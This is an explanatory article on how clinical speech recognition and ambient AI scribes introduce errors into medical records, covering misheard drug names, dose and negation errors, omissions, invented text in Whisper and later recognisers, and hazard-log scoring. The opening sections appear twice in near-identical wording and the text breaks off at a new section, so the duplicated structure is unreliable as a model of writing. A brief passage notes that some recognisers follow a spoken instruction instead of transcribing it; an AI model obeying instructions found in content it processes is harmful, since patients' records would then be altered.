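# Transcription errors in clinical speech recognition: risks to patients and testing before hospital rollout

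## How speech becomes a medical record

Clinical speech recognition is software that turns recorded speech into text for a patient's medical record. Hospitals have used it for roughly two decades, mostly for dictation, in which a clinician speaks the text of a note or report and the software writes it down. In the last few years a different product, the ambient scribe, has spread quickly. It records the whole consultation, transcribes it and passes the transcript to a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), which drafts the note for the clinician to review and sign. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, 2025) places health care in the middle of a scale that Enrico Coiera and colleagues proposed in 2018. The scale runs from people writing notes with the help of dictation and templates, through software that summarizes conversations, to software that does the paperwork alone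 and prompts people for input only in exceptional cases.

Speech goes through several steps before it becomes a signed note, and an error can enter at any of them. Suppose a doctor in an epilepsy clinic tells a patient, "We'll put your clobazam up to ten milligrams at night." Clobazam is an epilepsy drug, and clonazepam is a related, more common drug with a similar name that is many times stronger per milligram.

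### From microphone to transcript

Suppose the clinic uses an ambient scribe. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) watched consultations at general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands for *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*. The clinician typically greeted the patient, asked for consent and started recording on a desktop computer or a phone close enough to pick up the conversation. Software may then clean the audio. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells buyers to ask whether a product reduces background noise, boosts weak signals, filters out unwanted frequencies, or cuts interruptions and long silences. Cleaning usually helps, but if the software cuts a passage by mistake, no later step can restore it. If our doctor turns towards the door as she says "clobazam", the microphone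 picks up the middle of the word only faintly.

The recogniser, the program that does the actual speech recognition, divides the audio into slices of about a hundredth of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. From those measurements it calculates how well various words fit the sound. Sound alone rarely settles the matter, because people slur, rooms echo and many words resemble each other. So the recogniser also needs an estimate of how likely each sequence of words is in the first place. The textbook form of the calculation is:

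P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability that the doctor said these words, given the recording. The first factor on the right measures how well the words explain the sound. The second measures how common the word sequence is, which the recogniser has learned from large amounts of text or transcribed speech. The recogniser outputs the sequence with the highest product of these two factors that it can find.

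An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a rare drug name. Suppose a doctor says "clobazam" and the blurred sound fits that name three times as well as "clonazepam", but "clonazepam" appeared twenty times as often in similar sentences in the training material. The recogniser multiplies the two factors, so "clonazepam" scores nearly seven times higher. With clean audio, the sound might fit "clobazam" two hundred times as well, and the correct name would score ten times higher. Recognisers are therefore weakest on rare words in poor audio. Tests in a quiet room with a script of everyday complaints will miss most of these errors.

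Older recognisers handled the two factors in separate components and worked from a fixed list of words, so they could never output a drug name that was missing from the list. Many newer ones are single neural networks that build words out of fragments. They can spell a name that was not in their training data, but they choose each fragment partly based on the text already produced, so they still favour familiar sequences. Some products let a hospital supply a list of drug names to favour. This improves recognition of the listed names but sometimes causes the software to produce one that nobody said.

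Speech recognition mistakes are mostly real words in plausible places, so a spell-checker misses them. When the audio contains almost nothing, such as a pause or a rustle of paper, the system can rely entirely on which word sequences are likely and produce text that nobody spoke. Cullen (2026) points out in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* that even plain transcription can contain such invented content.

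An ambient scribe also has to work out who was talking. The software groups stretches of speech by voice characteristics and labels each group as a speaker, either before or after recognition, depending on the product. In our example, "ten milligrams at night" describes what the patient takes now if she says it, but a change of treatment if the doctor does. Labelling is harder when a parent or an interpreter is also in the room. In the survey behind *Ambient AI in primary care*, British general practitioners (GPs) who used scribes named consultations with several people present as the most frequent setting for errors, though speaker labels may not be the only reason.

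### From transcript to draft note

The transcript contains every word the recogniser detected in the audio, in the order people spoke, including false starts and small talk. Ten minutes of talk produces perhaps 1,500 words, while a clinical note might be 200 words long, under headings such as history, examination and plan. To turn the transcript into a note, the language model has to select, reorder and condense the content and put it into medical language. Our sentence might appear under the plan as "Increase clobazam to 10 mg nocte" ("nocte" means "at night").

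A language model produces likely text, piece by piece, from the transcript, the template and its instructions. How a recognition error affects that text depends on the rest of the input.

Drafting the note sometimes corrects a transcription error. The recogniser may get "clobazam" wrong in the plan but right earlier, when the patient said the drug was not controlling her seizures. The earlier mention makes "clobazam" the likelier word in the plan too, so the draft note can be right even though the transcript is wrong. The same process can also introduce an error. If the doctor is switching the patient from clonazepam to clobazam, the draft may use one name for both drugs, and the note would not record the switch.

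A language model can also hide the error. If the recogniser produced "we'll put your club is am up to ten", anyone reading the transcript would see that something had gone wrong and would ask, or play back the recording. But the model can turn that line into "Clonazepam increased to 10 mg at night". This is tidy and grammatical, qualities I associate with good notes, so nothing marks it as a guess.

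## How speech becomes a medical record

Clinical speech recognition is software that turns recorded speech into text for a patient's medical record. Hospitals have used it for roughly two decades, mostly for dictation, in which a clinician speaks the text of a note or report and the software writes it down. Ambient scribes, which have spread quickly in the last few years, record the whole consultation, transcribe it and pass the transcript to a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), which drafts the note for the clinician to review and sign. In *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung (2025) puts health care in the middle of a scale that Enrico Coiera and colleagues proposed in 2018. The scale runs from notes that people write with the help of dictation and templates, through software that helps turn conversations into summaries, to software that does the paperwork alone, with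 human input only in exceptional cases.

Speech goes through several steps before it becomes a signed note, and any of them can introduce an error. Suppose a doctor in an epilepsy clinic tells a patient, "We'll put your clobazam up to ten milligrams at night." Clobazam is an epilepsy drug. Clonazepam, a related and more common drug with a similar name, is many times stronger per milligram.

### From microphone to transcript

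In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) watched consultations that used an ambient scribe at general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands. The clinician typically greeted the patient, asked for consent and started recording on a desktop computer or a phone close enough to pick up the conversation. If a doctor turns towards the door while saying "clobazam", the microphone picks up the middle of the word only faintly. Software may then clean the audio. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells buyers to ask whether a product reduces background noise, boosts weak signals, filters out unwanted frequencies, or cuts interruptions and long silences. Cleaning usually helps, but if the software cuts a passage by mistake, later steps can't recover it.

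The recogniser, the program that does the actual speech recognition, typically divides the audio into slices of about a hundredth of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. From those measurements it calculates how well various words fit the sound. Sound alone rarely settles the matter, because people slur, rooms echo and many words resemble each other. So the recogniser also needs an estimate of how likely each sequence of words is in the first place. The textbook form of the calculation is:

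P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability that the doctor said these words, given the recording. The first factor on the right measures how well the words match the sound. The second measures how common the word sequence is, which the recogniser has learned from large amounts of text or transcribed speech. The recogniser outputs the sequence with the highest product it can find.

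In a hypothetical case, a clinician says the rare drug name "clobazam", and the blurred audio fits it three times as well as "clonazepam". But "clonazepam" appeared twenty times as often in similar sentences in the training material, so the recogniser rates it nearly seven times as likely overall. If the audio were clean, it might fit "clobazam" two hundred times as well, and the recogniser would then rate the correct name ten times as likely. Recognisers are therefore prone to errors on rare words in poor audio, and a test in a quiet room with a script of everyday complaints will mostly miss these errors.

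Older recognisers kept the two factors in separate components and worked from a fixed list of words, so they could never output a drug missing from the list. Many newer ones are single neural networks that build words out of fragments. They can spell a name that was absent from their training, but each fragment depends partly on the text already produced, so they still favour familiar sequences. Some products let a hospital supply a list of drug names to favour. This helps with the listed names, but it sometimes makes the recogniser output one that nobody said.

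The resulting mistakes are mostly real words in plausible places, so a spell-checker misses them. When the audio contains almost nothing, such as a pause or a rustle of paper, the system can rely entirely on which word sequences are likely and produce text that nobody spoke. Cullen (2026), in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, warns that even plain transcription can contain such invented content.

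An ambient scribe also has to separate the speakers. The software groups speech by voice characteristics and labels each group, either before or after recognition, depending on the product. In the clobazam sentence, "ten milligrams at night" describes the current dose if the patient says it but a change of treatment if the doctor does. Separating the speakers is harder when a parent or an interpreter is in the room. In the survey reported in *Ambient AI in primary care*, British general practitioners (GPs) who used scribes named consultations with several people present as the most frequent setting for errors, though wrong speaker labels may not be the only reason.

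### From transcript to draft note

The transcript is the recogniser's word-for-word text of the conversation, including false starts and small talk. Ten minutes of talk comes to perhaps 1,500 words, while a clinical note might have 200, under headings such as history, examination and plan. To turn the transcript into a note, the language model has to select, reorder and condense what was said and put it into medical language. The doctor's sentence might appear under the plan as "Increase clobazam to 10 mg nocte", where "nocte" means "at night".

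A language model produces likely text, piece by piece, based on the transcript, the template and its instructions. What happens to a recognition error depends on the rest of the transcript.

The language model sometimes corrects a misheard drug name when it writes the draft note. If the patient said earlier that the clobazam was not controlling her seizures, and the recogniser got the name right that time, the model is more likely to write "clobazam" in the plan too. The note can then be correct even though the transcript was wrong. The same process can also introduce an error. If the doctor is switching the patient from clonazepam to clobazam, the model may use one name for both drugs, and the note will not record the switch.

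A language model can also hide the error. If the recogniser had produced "we'll put your club is am up to ten", anyone reading the transcript would see that something had gone wrong. A language model can turn that into "Clonazepam increased to 10 mg at night", which is grammatical and not marked as a guess.

The language model can also make errors when the transcript is perfect. Notes from epilepsy clinics often record advice about driving, so a draft may include "driving advice given" when nobody mentioned driving. In Cullen's example, a doctor advises a patient to quit smoking, but the note records advice to avoid house fires. NHS England warns of a subtler error, in which a patient's hypothetical remark is recorded as a confirmed diagnosis. A supplier's figure for transcription accuracy therefore covers only part of the process. NHS England also distinguishes between the two steps in law,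 treating plain transcription as probably outside medical device rules and summarisation as probably inside them.

### Review, entry and reuse

After the consultation, the clinician stops the recording, reads the draft note, corrects it and approves it. *Beyond human ears* describes some products that process speech live and others that process it after the visit. When a draft arrives later, the clinician may have seen other patients in the meantime. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a 16-week trial at outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast, in which clinicians accepted an average of 58% of the scribe's outputs into the record without changes. This could be because the drafts were good or because clinicians read them quickly, and the percentage alone isn't enough to determine which.

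The note then has to get into the right patient's record. An integrated scribe writes directly to the electronic record. With a stand-alone scribe, often a phone app, the clinician copies the text and pastes it into the record. NHS England calls integration essential, partly because manual copying can introduce errors and notes that aren't linked to a patient's record can end up in the wrong one. Cresswell and colleagues found that many clinicians used stand-alone tools anyway because they are easier to adopt.

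Once the sentence is in the record, software may extract clinical codes from it or build a referral letter around it. Other clinicians paste old notes into new ones, a habit that Leung links to records growing steadily longer. Increasingly, a second language model also summarises the record. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians reported using AI to summarise patients' charts, up from 12% in 2024. If "clonazepam 10 mg" was not corrected during the review, the summary will probably repeat it. A doctor who was not in the room may open the record six months later and have no recording to check, because suppliers and hospitals differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts.

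### Who checks the text, and against what

Hospitals arrange the checking in three main ways.

| Arrangement | What the software produces | Who checks it | What the checker compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation corrected by the clinician | The clinician's own wording, as text | The clinician, usually straight after speaking | Memory of what they have just said |
| Dictation corrected by a transcriptionist | The clinician's own wording, as text | A professional transcriptionist, then the clinician who signs | The recording; for the clinician, memory from hours or days before |
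| Ambient scribe | A note that a language model composed from the conversation | The clinician | Memory of the whole consultation, and the transcript if the product shows it |

Only the transcriptionist routinely listens to the audio. A transcriptionist who hears "clobazam" and sees "clonazepam" on the screen can correct it immediately. But the transcriptionist has never met the patient, and can only query the drug name if the doctor said the wrong one. Clinicians who correct their own dictation know the patient and what they meant to say, but they usually work without the recording.

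A clinician who dictates has already decided what belongs in the note, but with an ambient scribe the language model makes that selection. The reviewer therefore has to check for omissions as well as errors, and nothing in the draft shows where something was left out. The scribe also cannot capture anything that nobody said aloud, such as a normal examination finding or the reason for ruling out a diagnosis. Clinicians in the Midlands study had to change how they talked so that the scribe would capture their reasoning. If a product does not let clinicians open the transcript, they can check the draft only against memory. Transcript access is one of the questions on NHS England's list for buyers.

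Product names do not reliably show which arrangement a hospital has. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found GPs dictating loosely into ambient scribes and getting organised notes back. Only one person is speaking, as in dictation, but a language model has rewritten the words, so the clinician has to check the result as they would any other scribe's draft.

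### How many clinicians use ambient scribes

Estimates of how many UK GPs use ambient scribes are high but inconsistent. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 UK GPs in September and October 2025 and found that 40% were using one, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a figure of 14% among 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025. Neither survey drew a random sample, and usage cannot have nearly tripled in a few weeks, so the gap must come largely from who answered. Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company, and their sample was younger and more male than the profession. Weighting the answers by sex and role raised their estimate slightly, to 43%, so those two characteristics do not explain the difference.

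*AI tools for doctors* (Howden, 2026) reports that around 40% of Australian GPs use AI scribes, based on a November 2025 poll by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners. The college's news service ran the poll. *GPs AI scribe use doubles in one year* (Wisbey, 2025) reported 22% for August 2024. Cullen, citing Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record*, puts the figure at more than 40% of Australian "doctors". That figure seems to come from the same poll, in which case it covers GPs who chose to answer and no hospital specialists.

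US adoption figures depend on whether they count hospitals or doctors. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals using Epic, the country's largest records system, had adopted a scribe by June 2025. The study counted a hospital if its parent organisation had installed a scribe or was installing one, so some of these hospitals may not yet have been using it. Reported use among individual doctors is much lower. In a winter 2025–26 survey by Doximity, an online network for US physicians, 29% of respondents used voice-based documentation such as scribes, up from 20% the previous spring. The American Medical Association's figure is similar, at 28%, but it covers AI-assisted billing codes, charts and visit notes, a broader category than scribes.

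For someone deciding on a rollout, how clinicians come to use scribes may matter more than the exact percentage. Among the current users Derksen and colleagues surveyed, 63% had chosen their product on a colleague's recommendation, and 26% had it because their practice commissioned it (respondents could give several reasons). Only 55% had it integrated with their computer system. Clinicians may well be pasting in scribe notes already at a hospital that is still deciding whether to introduce the technology. Morris, Shand and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*, plan to measure time, cost and staff experience at four NHS trusts, but not the clinical accuracy of the notes. Results are due in February 2027.

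## Which transcription errors can harm a patient

Most transcription errors, such as a dropped "um" or a misspelled street name, do no harm. An error is clinically significant if it could plausibly change a patient's diagnosis, treatment or follow-up. When Zhou and colleagues checked dictated notes from two US hospital systems in 2018, the clinically significant errors often involved medications or diagnoses, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *More on Speech Recognition Software Errors* (2018). Many clinically significant errors are only a word or a digit long. Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, points out that a transcript with 95% of its words right can still name the wrong drug.

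### Drugs, doses and allergies

Many drug names are rare words, and a recogniser working from poor audio tends to replace a rare word with a more common one, such as clobazam with clonazepam. Products that combine two drugs are even harder to transcribe. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories, a scribe given both video and audio wrote solifenacin with tamsulosin instead of dutasteride with tamsulosin. Dutasteride shrinks an enlarged prostate, whereas solifenacin calms an overactive bladder and can leave some men with an enlarged prostate unable to pass urine. Both combinations are real products, so the wrong one looks normal on a medication list.

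Dose errors occur partly because the software must both recognise spoken numbers and convert them into digits, and a mistake at either step can add a zero. The Joint Commission's *Speech recognition technology translates to patient risk* (2015), a bulletin from a body that accredits US hospitals, gives the example of a clinician who said "40 mg of Lasix" and got "400 mg" in the record. Lasix makes the kidneys shed fluid, and ten times the intended dose could leave a patient severely dehydrated and low in potassium. Smaller errors are harder to spot. The video-equipped scribe recorded a 145 mg strength as 160 mg, which few readers would question. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) identifies dose quantities as especially consequential because a microphone cannot capture the box or label that would confirm the amount.

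Talk about allergies is usually brief, often one question and a one-word answer, so the software has little context. "No known allergies" is also a stock phrase in medical notes, which makes it a likely guess when the answer is unclear. The video-equipped scribe recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known". Missing a drug allergy is more dangerous, because the next prescriber may rely on the allergy entry. In another of the Joint Commission's examples, a clinician dictated "Allergies: Sulfa" and then "next", probably a command to move to the next field. The software apparently ran the words together and wrote "Xopenex", an asthma drug. The note therefore omitted the patient's real allergy and listed a useful drug as one to avoid.

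An invented allergy can also harm a patient. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes a chest-pain consultation in which the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin early in a suspected heart attack, and this entry could stop them from giving it.

### Negation, numbers and sides

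"No" and "not" are short words that people often say quickly, and losing one reverses a sentence's meaning while the sentence still reads normally. In an example from the Joint Commission, the software dropped "no" from a statement that a patient "had no episodes of unconsciousness" on the way to hospital. After a head injury, loss of consciousness can decide whether a patient gets a brain scan, so dropping "no" could lead to an unnecessary scan, and adding it could lead a doctor to skip one the patient needs.

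Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, measured how often negation errors occur. They ran recordings of 272 simulated consultations through a recogniser and a language model, first clean and then with added noise. In one recording, a patient denied seeing a larger circular rash, but the recogniser omitted the "don't". A circular rash is a typical sign of Lyme disease, so the error could lead a doctor to prescribe antibiotics. Even with clean audio, 19% of the consultations had at least one clinically relevant item whose negation differed from the human transcript. With other people talking quietly in the background, the figure rose to 35%. The scenarios came from a format for examining medical students that includes many symptoms to confirm or deny, so ordinary consultations may offer fewer chances for this error.

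Numbers and units get mistranscribed in much the same way, since "two hours" and "two days" fit equally well into most sentences. Jiang and colleagues describe a patient whose pain had been intense for two hours, which the noisy transcript recorded as two days. For many conditions, that difference determines whether the patient needs emergency care or an appointment next week. Another patient could climb three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless, which became "three or four steps". This error makes a mild limitation look severe, and a doctor might order heart tests or advise against an operation because of it.

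The surrounding words give a recogniser almost no help in telling left from right. "Left knee" and "right knee" are about equally common, so it has to choose mainly by sound, and many doctors also say "right" before they start an examination. Often nobody says the side, because the patient points and says "this one". Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, read scripted consultations aloud to two commercial scribes. One error was an examination section that left out which ear the findings came from. A colleague following up an ear infection would not know which ear to examine. If a note names the wrong side and the error gets into a surgical referral, the surgeon could operate on the wrong part of the body, although checks before surgery should catch it.

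### Speakers, omissions and inventions

A scribe that confuses the speakers can turn a patient's complaint into a doctor's finding, or the reverse, as *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* explains. If a patient says "my stomach feels hard" and the note records a hard abdomen under the examination, a surgeon would take that as a possible sign of peritonitis, a life-threatening inflammation. A scribe can also label the speakers correctly but mix up the people they are talking about. Fox and colleagues found a note that attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother. A parent's cancer usually counts for more than a grandparent's when doctors decide who needs early screening.

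Omissions occur partly because the language model has to condense what was said. It can easily drop something important, especially if the template has no obvious place for it. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, the doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice and no diagnosis. If the patient comes back with worse pain, the next doctor cannot tell what the first one thought was wrong and may take longer to reconsider it. The model can also keep a warning but make it less urgent. In another case, the doctor named sudden weight gain as a reason to make contact urgently, but the note included it in the routine booking instruction.

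Invented findings often result from the note's template. If it has a heading for the physical examination, a model may write something there because most of the notes it learned from have text under that heading. Two of the products that Fox and colleagues audited wrote examination findings for telephone consultations. In one case, the note described the rash even though the doctor had said aloud that an examination was impossible. Noise can also cause invented text at the recognition stage. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, the sentence "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug) was added to the transcript of a patient with an aching ankle. Invented normal findings are probably worse than invented abnormal ones, since the next doctor may read "chest clear" and decide not to listen to the chest.

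Clipped phrases in notes make planned actions look completed. When "We'll get an ECG" is shortened to "ECG", the note no longer shows that the test is still to be done. Fox and colleagues found a note that listed an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as performed in clinic that day when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. Anyone relying on that note would have no reason to book the test.

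### A scheme for sorting errors

To count these errors, a hospital needs fixed categories. Hose, Handley and colleagues proposed a set in the 2025 paper *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*. Their system covers an AI system's inputs and outputs, and they tried it on chatbots that answer patients' questions and on an ambient scribe. Researchers who audit scribes mostly use its four classes of output error. The examples here come from Biro and colleagues, who applied the same classes to their two scribes.

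| Class | Meaning | Example | Dangerous errors that usually belong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note leaves out key information | The examination section does not state which ear | Missing diagnoses, warnings and allergies |
| Addition | The note contains inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | The note links a drug to flare-ups that the patient had not mentioned | Invented findings and allergies |
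| Wrong output | The note gives incorrect information | The note links contrast to the wrong test | Wrong drugs, doses, units, sides and speakers; plans recorded as done |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is correct but does not suit the clinical context | The note dwells on steroid injections that did not matter to the visit | Urgent warnings filed under routine advice |

The four classes describe the form of an error but not how much harm it could do. "Wrong output" covers both a tenfold overdose and a trivial mix-up. Hose and colleagues therefore rated clinical significance separately. Of the 66 scribe errors they found across 11 simulated visits, 83% were omissions. They rated 55% of the errors as low in clinical significance, 45% as moderate and none as high. Eleven visits are too few to show that serious errors are rare. The results are also probably not independent of the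 study by Biro and colleagues, which shares several authors and reports 66 errors for one of its products, again 83% of them omissions.

The class of an error can also depend on whether reviewers look at the transcript or the note. When a recogniser drops "no" from a sentence, the transcript has an omission, but the resulting note has a wrong output, because it lists a symptom the patient denied. A hospital should decide in advance which of the two its reviewers will classify. If the supplier gives access to the transcript, the hospital should also record whether the recogniser or the language model caused each error, because a list of drug names may fix a recogniser's error but will not fix a language model's.

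Some errors don't fit well into any class. Fox and colleagues describe a doctor who proposed a thumb splint, immediately retracted it and chose a wrist brace. The notes from two products recorded the splint as applied. A reviewer could call this a wrong output, but a search of the transcript would find support for it, because the doctor did mention the splint. Fox and colleagues could not place the error in the published categories they used, though they saw it in only one consultation. A scheme for judging text also misses an error-free note filed in the wrong patient's record, and it has no class for findings that nobody said aloud.

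### Invented text in Whisper and its successors

Invented text in speech recognition drew wide attention because of Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language difficulty that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group without aphasia. They cut nearly 40 hours of recordings into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

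Koenecke and colleagues transcribed the same audio twice to find inventions, because Whisper's inventions often differed between runs. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. They looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and had more words than the speaker had said, then checked them by hand. They confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because the method misses any invention that was the same in both transcripts.

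Koenecke and colleagues judged the invented text harmful in 38% of the transcripts that contained it. Examples included violence, made-up relatives or health problems, and links to websites. After a sentence about a rescuer arriving, Whisper added a worker "who sustained critical shock". Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group. Silence seems to explain part of the gap. It filled 41% of the aphasia recordings and 15% of the others, and segments with a larger share of silence were more likely to contain invented text. Consultations also have plenty of silence, while the doctor types, examines the patient or waits for an answer.

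By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The test did not fully support that conclusion, because they had chosen segments that Whisper had got wrong, and another recogniser might fail on different recordings.

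Later work found that other recognisers also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check transcripts of corporate earnings calls produced by seven recognisers, including Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet and versions of Whisper. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of clips. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Most inventions were short phrases such as "thank you". A language model judged that more than a quarter of each recogniser's inventions severely distorted the meaning.

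Newer recognisers built around a large language model still have this problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three such systems, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, produced text for 25% to 29% of noise recordings that should have produced none. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports low hallucination rates on parliamentary speeches but rates of up to 20% on noisier phone calls. These recognisers also fail in new ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists some that translate speech instead of transcribing it, or follow a spoken instruction instead of writing it down. If a doctor with a bilingual patient says "translate that for your mother", the transcript could contain a translation rather than the doctor's words.

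Transcription models have improved, though none of the figures reported here comes from medical consultations. OpenAI reported that its December 2025 model produced about 90% fewer inventions than the second version of Whisper in an internal test with background noise and silence. In July 2026 it published *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe*, a guide to adopting its newer models. Microsoft released MAI-Transcribe-2.5 on December 3, 2026. The model accepts a custom list of up to 10,000 terms, including drug names, and makes 66% fewer errors than its predecessor in identifying who said each word in complex meetings, according to IT之家's *全球最佳转录AI模型* (2026).

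Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, is still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). The model produced words for 62% of 42 clips that contained room noise but no speech. Zolkepli attributes this to its reliance on likely word sequences, which also makes speech recognisers get rare drug names wrong.

Training a recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it delete real speech. One version of Whisper, retrained partly on recordings without speech, wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise clips. But it recovered only 41% of the phrases actually in the audio, compared with 70% for large-v3, and it deleted the speech in 58% of clips with repeated words. Zolkepli got better results by also training on computer-generated speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, which gave the model examples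 of when to write them as well as when not to. The best version wrote words for 2% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the phrases. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier which recogniser and version the product uses, and should test for lost speech, such as a patient's quiet "no", as well as for invented text.

### Documented injuries

The Joint Commission's bulletin opens with the case of a woman with lifelong diabetes who went into hospital with a blood clot in her dialysis port and then moved to a rehabilitation hospital. The nurse who passed on her details should have used the transfer order and the checked list of her medicines, but used a copy of the doctor's dictated discharge summary, which gave her insulin dose as 80 units instead of 8. She received the wrong dose, suffered brain damage and cardiac arrest, and died. In 2012 an Alabama jury awarded her family $140 million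 in punitive damages.

The published account of this case does not establish that software made the error, though people often cite it as a speech recognition error. The Joint Commission classes it as speech recognition with a third-party editor, but its only detail about the transcription is that the summary had been sent outside the United States "for editing". Software may have got the dose wrong and an editor may have missed it, or a person may have typed the wrong number. The verdict is good evidence that one wrong digit in a transcribed note can kill a patient, but it does not confirm that speech recognition caused this death. It is also not evidence about ambient scribes, which came later.

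Nobody has a reliable figure for how often transcription errors injure patients. Studies usually measure potential harm. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, for example, physicians graded the errors in 356 AI-drafted notes from 0 to 5 by the harm each could cause if left uncorrected. In the 2026 editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro still treat whether scribe errors have clinical consequences as an open question, and call for systematic measurement of harm.

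Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. Mui (2026) argues in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* that existing safety systems are poorly suited to reconstructing errors that involve AI. If the epilepsy patient takes clonazepam instead of clobazam and arrives at an emergency department barely conscious, the staff will probably report a medication error. To trace it to the scribe, someone would have to compare the note with the recording, which the supplier may have deleted months earlier. A hospital may therefore have no reported injuries from its scribe even if the scribe has caused some.

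### Scoring five errors in a hazard log

Without injury figures, a hospital has to rank dangers by judgement. The usual tool is a hazard log, which lists the ways a system could harm patients, with the severity, likelihood and safeguards for each. Engineers also score detectability, using a method called failure mode and effects analysis. *Automated Computation of Therapies Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2024) describes scoring each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detectability, then combining the scores into a "risk priority number", normally by multiplying them. Failures that are harder to detect get higher detectability scores. In a medical imaging example, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives a hidden error 10 and a visibly faulty output 3.

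*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to clinical summaries written by a language model, with scales from 1 to 5. Reviewers tried it on 36 discharge summaries, and by the second round they agreed well on how severe each error was and how easy it was to detect. The method is a reasonable starting point for scribes, although the summaries came from only four patients.

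The log below also uses scales from 1 to 5. For severity, 1 means no effect and 5 means death or permanent injury. For likelihood, 1 means fewer than one note in 10,000, and each further point raises the upper limit tenfold, so 2 means up to one in 1,000 and 4 means up to one in 10. For the last scale, 1 means any reader would notice the error and 5 means nothing in the note reveals it. The scores are invented for illustration.

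| Error | Severity | Likelihood | Hard to notice | Product | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note omits a warning to call urgently about sudden weight gain | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 | A required field for warnings |
| "8 units of insulin" becomes "80 units" | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 | Comparison with the current prescription |
| A planned ECG appears as done | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 | A check that every completed test has a result |
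| "Left knee" becomes "right knee" in a referral | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 | Confirmation of the side with the patient |
| The insulin dose becomes "ate you knits" | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | Review before signing |

In this example, garbled insulin doses are much more common than readable but wrong ones, yet they score less than a third as much. Suppose 10,000 draft notes contain 200 garbled doses and 5 readable but wrong ones. Clinicians correct 99% of the garbled doses, because a phrase like "ate you knits" makes no sense. They correct 40% of the wrong doses, because "80 units" is an ordinary phrase and some patients take that much. After review, 2 garbled doses and 3 wrong doses remain. A nurse would have to ask what a garbled dose means but could give "80 units" without asking.

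Familiarity makes fluent errors harder to see. Patient Safety Solutions describes showing audiences medical orders with obvious gaps, which people fill in without noticing ("of course they meant milligrams"). Some hospitals print a disclaimer on their notes saying that speech recognition may have inserted the wrong word and asking readers to use context to find it. That may help readers catch the garbled dose, but the context around "80 units" is normal, so a disclaimer should not count as a safeguard in the log.

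The omitted warning has the highest score, even though its severity is only 3, because omissions are common and hard to notice. The patient heard the warning, so the main danger is that the next clinician will not know about it. Biro and colleagues similarly point out that a clinician has to remember what was said to find an omission, whereas a wrong dose is visible on the screen.

The scores only show order, so a product of 60 does not mean five times the danger of a product of 12, and multiplying them can rank a frequent nuisance above a rare fatal error. It is safer to require a specific safeguard for any error with a severity of 5, whatever its product, and to use the products to rank the rest. The likelihood scores are also guesses until the hospital has counted errors in its own notes.

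## Measuring errors by clinical consequence

Developers of speech recognition usually measure errors with the word error rate, which counts every wrong word equally, regardless of how much harm it could do.

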